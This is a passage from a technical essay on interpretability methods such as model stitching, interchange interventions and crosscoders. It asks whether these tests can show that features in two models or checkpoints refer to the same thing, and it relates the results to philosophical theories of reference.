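The four-cell test runs separately at each checkpoint. A researcher can also move activations from one model into another and see whether the second model can use them. The best-known method, model stitching, joins the first layers of one model, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. In between is a small trainable map *S*, usually linear. If *A* is the sender and *B* the receiver, the stitched model computes

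$$B_{>l}\big(S(A_{\le l}(x))\big),$$

where *l* is the layer at which they join. Only *S* learns, while the rest stays fixed. If the stitched model is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own, researchers count the two as compatible at that layer.

Stitching is appealing partly because it tests how a model uses its features, which similarity scores ignore. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites evidence that such scores can miss changes that strongly affect a model's predictions and react to differences that don't matter. The two approaches are still related. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) proved that, under some conditions on the later layers, the similarity of two models' kernels limits how much accuracy stitching can lose.

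Two models can be stitched together successfully even when they capture different information, although many researchers took a successful stitch to show that the information was similar. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using models whose information they controlled. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on greyscale handwritten digits, then trained the stitch to connect each colour with a digit. At every layer they tried, the stitched model classified colour patches with 100% accuracy, while the receiver had reached 99.0% on digits.

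They then stitched pairs with even less in common. They generated the clustered noise in the table without a sending model, by choosing a random vector for each class and scattering points around it to imitate a model's activations. The stylised images are ordinary photographs with misleading textures, which force a model to rely on shape.

| Source of activations | Receiver | Where they join | Stitched accuracy | Receiver alone |
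|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | Photographs | Before the third block | 96.6% | 76.1% |
| Photographs, ten classes | Birdsong | Before the last layer | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Photographs | Stylised images | Before the last layer | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised images | Photographs | Before the last layer | 49.2% | 76.1% |

As the last row shows, stitching can fail, and the noise also failed when they inserted it before either of the first two blocks. Smith and colleagues think that the successes came mainly from activations that were well clustered. When they spread out the noise around each centre, the stitched accuracy fell. The mathematics supports them. If the centres *c*₁, …, *c*₁₀ of ten clusters are linearly independent, then for any ten target points *d*₁, …, *d*₁₀ there is a matrix *W* with

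$$Wc_k=d_k\qquad\text{for every }k .$$

A linear stitch can therefore send red to zero and green to one, or red to one and green to two. In one experiment, stitching a digit model to itself made it classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, and this worked especially well in the later layers.

Many of these stitches learned from labels that the experimenters had made up, whereas a normal stitching study gives both models the same task. But Smith and colleagues also ran the normal version, in which both models had to classify digits and each digit always appeared on its own background colour. A sender that had learned to go by colour passed the test with a receiver that had learned to go by shape.

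The same can happen in the tank example. If an early checkpoint represents only the gauge reading and a later one answers questions about the tank's level, a stitch can map "reads full" onto "is full". The stitched model would be wrong only on the 20 entries with a stuck gauge.

### Testing what the sender ignores

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) traced the problem to input differences that do not affect the sender's activations. A colour model gives a red 3 and a red 7 the same activation, whereas a shape model gives them different ones. Ordinary stitching never tests such pairs. The repaired method therefore starts from random noise and adjusts it until the sender gives it almost the same activation as a real training image. It then trains the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's responses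 to them as targets. The stitch can learn something useful if the receiver responds to an artificial image much as it does to the real one. Otherwise, the targets have little to do with the real image.

Their receiver was a network trained on CIFAR-10. They stitched four senders into it: the same network, one that started from different random weights, one trained in a different way, and one that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel planted in each. They measured how well the stitched model's predictions agreed with the receiver's. Under ordinary stitching, even the pixel model agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. With the repair, its agreement quickly fell to chance, and the other senders lost agreement roughly in proportion to how much they differed from the receiver. The repair doesn't work if the stitch is trained only on the correct labels, because they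 contain no information about how the receiver responds to the artificial images.

This method has an advantage over the behavioural tests because the tester doesn't have to name the rival. If the early checkpoint ignores dipsticks, a search for inputs it can't tell apart should produce entries that differ in the dipstick measurement. The later checkpoint would respond to them differently, and the stitch would fail. But the search gradually adjusts pixels, whereas a log entry consists of separate words. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They also acknowledge that they have no independent standard of true similarity and judged the method partly by whether its results fitted intuitive expectations.

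### Model Alignment Search

A stitch replaces everything the receiver had at that layer. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combined stitching with the interchange intervention so that only the relevant part moves. Each model *i* has its own rotation *Q*ᵢ (with a scale factor), which turns its activations so that the information in question occupies certain axes. A matrix *D*, with ones for those axes and zeros elsewhere, selects them. To move the information from model *j* into model *i*, the method computes

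$$h_i'=Q_i^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_i\,h_i(b)+D\,Q_j\,h_j(s)\big).$$

The term with *I* − *D* keeps the rest of the receiving model's activation. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each model, which makes the rotations less likely to depend on activity that has no effect on behaviour. The score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

This test is stricter than stitching. In networks that had to count tokens, the new method could capture the behaviour in as few as four dimensions, while a stitch worked almost perfectly with only two. A stitch can use activity that the sending network itself never uses, and it needs only one workable activation for each answer.

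Grant also trained small recurrent networks on related counting tasks. One group read between 1 and 20 tokens and had to produce the same number of responses. A second group had to produce the remainder after division by four, and a third the nearest multiple of three. Within each of these networks, Grant could swap a single "number" variable. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks represented number differently. Some may have kept only the remainder. But two networks could also represent the same count in ways that no rotation can align, so a failed transfer is not enough to show that two features have different referents.

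For the tank, the method could take the feature's value when an early checkpoint processes an entry with a stuck gauge and put it into the later checkpoint, which would then answer the display and overflow questions. Grant warns that the method can't guarantee that a swap moves only that value. Even if the swap succeeds, both features may stand for the reading or both for the level, so someone would still need the four kinds of entry to tell which.

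### States the model never enters

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swaps often produce activations that the model could not have produced by itself, contrary to an assumption behind every swap. Suppose that a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, with the source at (*r*, 0) and the base at (0, *r*). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2 *r* from the centre, about 41% further out than the disc's edge. They proved that, with enough swaps, something like this happens for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods, including Distributed Alignment Search and reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and in each case the altered activations were further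 from the natural ones than natural activations are from one another.

Some of these departures are harmless because they lie along directions that don't affect what the later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that normal inputs never activate. The model may then give the predicted answer for reasons unrelated to how it normally works, or change its behaviour on questions that the test didn't include.

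The early checkpoint is especially at risk because it may never have had an activation in which "tank full" was on and everything else about the entry indicated a half-empty tank. Its answer after such a swap could be an accident. The four-cell design allows a partial check, because a successful swap imitates a real kind of entry. If the feature stands for the level, switching it on in a base with a full reading and a half-empty tank should produce an activation like those from entries in which both are full. Grant and colleagues use a similar idea as a remedy. Their method penalises distance from natural activations that have the intended values while it learns which directions to swap. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced departures from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

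### Maps that can match anything

The results of Distributed Alignment Search and related methods also depend on how flexible their maps are. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every neural network perfectly matches every algorithm for its task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and find an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

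They confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With non-linear maps, the untrained models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. A tester with such a map could therefore "find" the reading, the level or both in any checkpoint.

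Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but makes the test depend on the linear representation hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers the restriction plausible, since later parts of a network can easily use information that is linearly available. It also reports that some neuroscientists consider even linear maps too permissive, but that small recurrent networks sometimes store information non-linearly. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network is a sensible precaution, because any accuracy it reaches there comes from the map.

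The swap in the four-cell test is less vulnerable because it uses a direction that the crosscoder has already fixed, so no part of it is fitted to the answers it is supposed to explain.

### Training a model whose referent is known

In real models, nobody knows independently what a feature refers to, so we can't say how often any of these tests is right. The most useful experiment would be to train small models on a simulated plant, where the experimenter decides what each feature should stand for, and then change what the models know.

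In one possible version, every log entry gives a gauge reading and a dipstick measurement, which disagree half the time, and ends with the question "Full?". At first, the right answer depends only on the gauge. Once a feature for the gauge reading has formed, and the four-cell test has confirmed what sets it and what it affects, the experimenter copies the model and continues training in four ways.

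| Further training | Does the referent change? |
|---|---|
| More of the same logs | No |
| New texts about floats, mechanics and repairs, with answers that still depend on the gauge | No |
| Answers that depend on the dipstick, with the layers after the feature held fixed | Yes |
| Rewards that depend on the dipstick, given only on entries where both instruments agree | Depends on the theory |

In the third case, holding the later layers fixed encourages the model to keep using the old feature for its answers while the earlier layers learn to set that feature according to the level. In the fourth, the model's weights could stay unchanged because it already answers every question correctly. Theories that define a feature's function by what training rewarded may still imply that the feature has a new referent.

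Other researchers would then get each pair of checkpoints and a log in which the gauge and the tank agree in 99.8% of entries, without knowing which kind of training the model had received. They could apply crosscoders, separate dictionaries, Bayazit and colleagues' relative effects, stitching and interchange interventions. A good method would detect a change in the third case and none in the first two. The second case is the most important test for false alarms, because the model has learned a great deal without any change of referent. With 20 models in each group, a method that detected all 20 changes would have a true detection rate of at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

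Parts of this experiment already exist. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers of about 4,000 parameters each on artificial worlds with a known structure. In each world, a cause is either plus or minus, and each of its two effects matches it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The model reads the three values in random order and predicts the next one. If the probability is 0.9, two plus effects make it 98.8% likely that the cause is plus, while one of each leaves it at 50%. The transformers developed an internal representation of this probability, and changing it shifted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires. They also handled combinations that the researchers had held back from training. This is good evidence that researchers can establish how a feature relates to a hidden cause. The experiment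 still needs a second phase in which the world changes.

Other work includes a known change but not a known referent. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests a modified crosscoder on ten models with known fine-tuning. In all ten, the crosscoder found at least one feature that causally affected the new behaviour, while the other dictionary methods did so in four to six. But finding some feature connected with a change is easier than detecting that a shared feature now stands for something else. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) generates artificial activations from a known list of concepts, so the researcher can check whether a match pairs the right ones. However, these activations don't produce any behaviour that the concepts could affect.

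*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) may come closest. It describes two models fine-tuned on the same target answers. The only difference was how cues in the input were related to those answers. Cross-patching, which measures how far a change in the late layers depends on the model's earlier state, gave different profiles for the two models. So a causal test can detect a difference that the target answers alone would not reveal. One could adapt this to the plant by fine-tuning two models on the same answers to "Full?", with the gauge as the cue for one and the dipstick for the other.

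### Which views the tests can embarrass

These tests could weaken the shared-world view most, because it treats a match between two capable models as evidence of a common referent. If the four-cell test often found that matching features followed different things and affected different answers, this evidence would be weak. Separating cases and choices could weaken it in a similar way if the tester had traced them to the features. The stitching results already weaken the view, since Smith and colleagues point out that photographs, birdsong and random noise can hardly share a model of reality. But the Platonic hypothesis relies mainly on similarity scores, which the stitching experiments don't refute. The natural latents theorem is also unaffected, because it guarantees only that one model's concept can be computed from another's.

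Interchange interventions and correction tests cannot contradict a strict role theory, because the interventions measure role and the correction tests examine part of it. The second kind of further training is more of a problem for the role theorist, because the feature acquires connections with floats and mechanics while its referent, by design, stays the same. If tests of role flagged a change as often in this case as when the referent really changed, role would be a poor guide to reference. A role theorist who treats reference as a separate part of meaning could accept that.

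Externalist theories differ in how testable they are. Fodor's test and Shea's account both involve claims about which connection explains a feature's activity or success, and an experimenter can check these claims by breaking one connection at a time. Tests of the model can't refute a theory that relies on training history alone, because the fourth kind of training may leave no difference for them to detect. The historical theorist can accept this, but then can't cite any test of the model as support for the theory.

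These tests also cannot refute the deflationary view, because deflationists already accept every fact the tests could reveal about the model's behaviour. They would object only to treating the four-cell results as evidence of some further fact.
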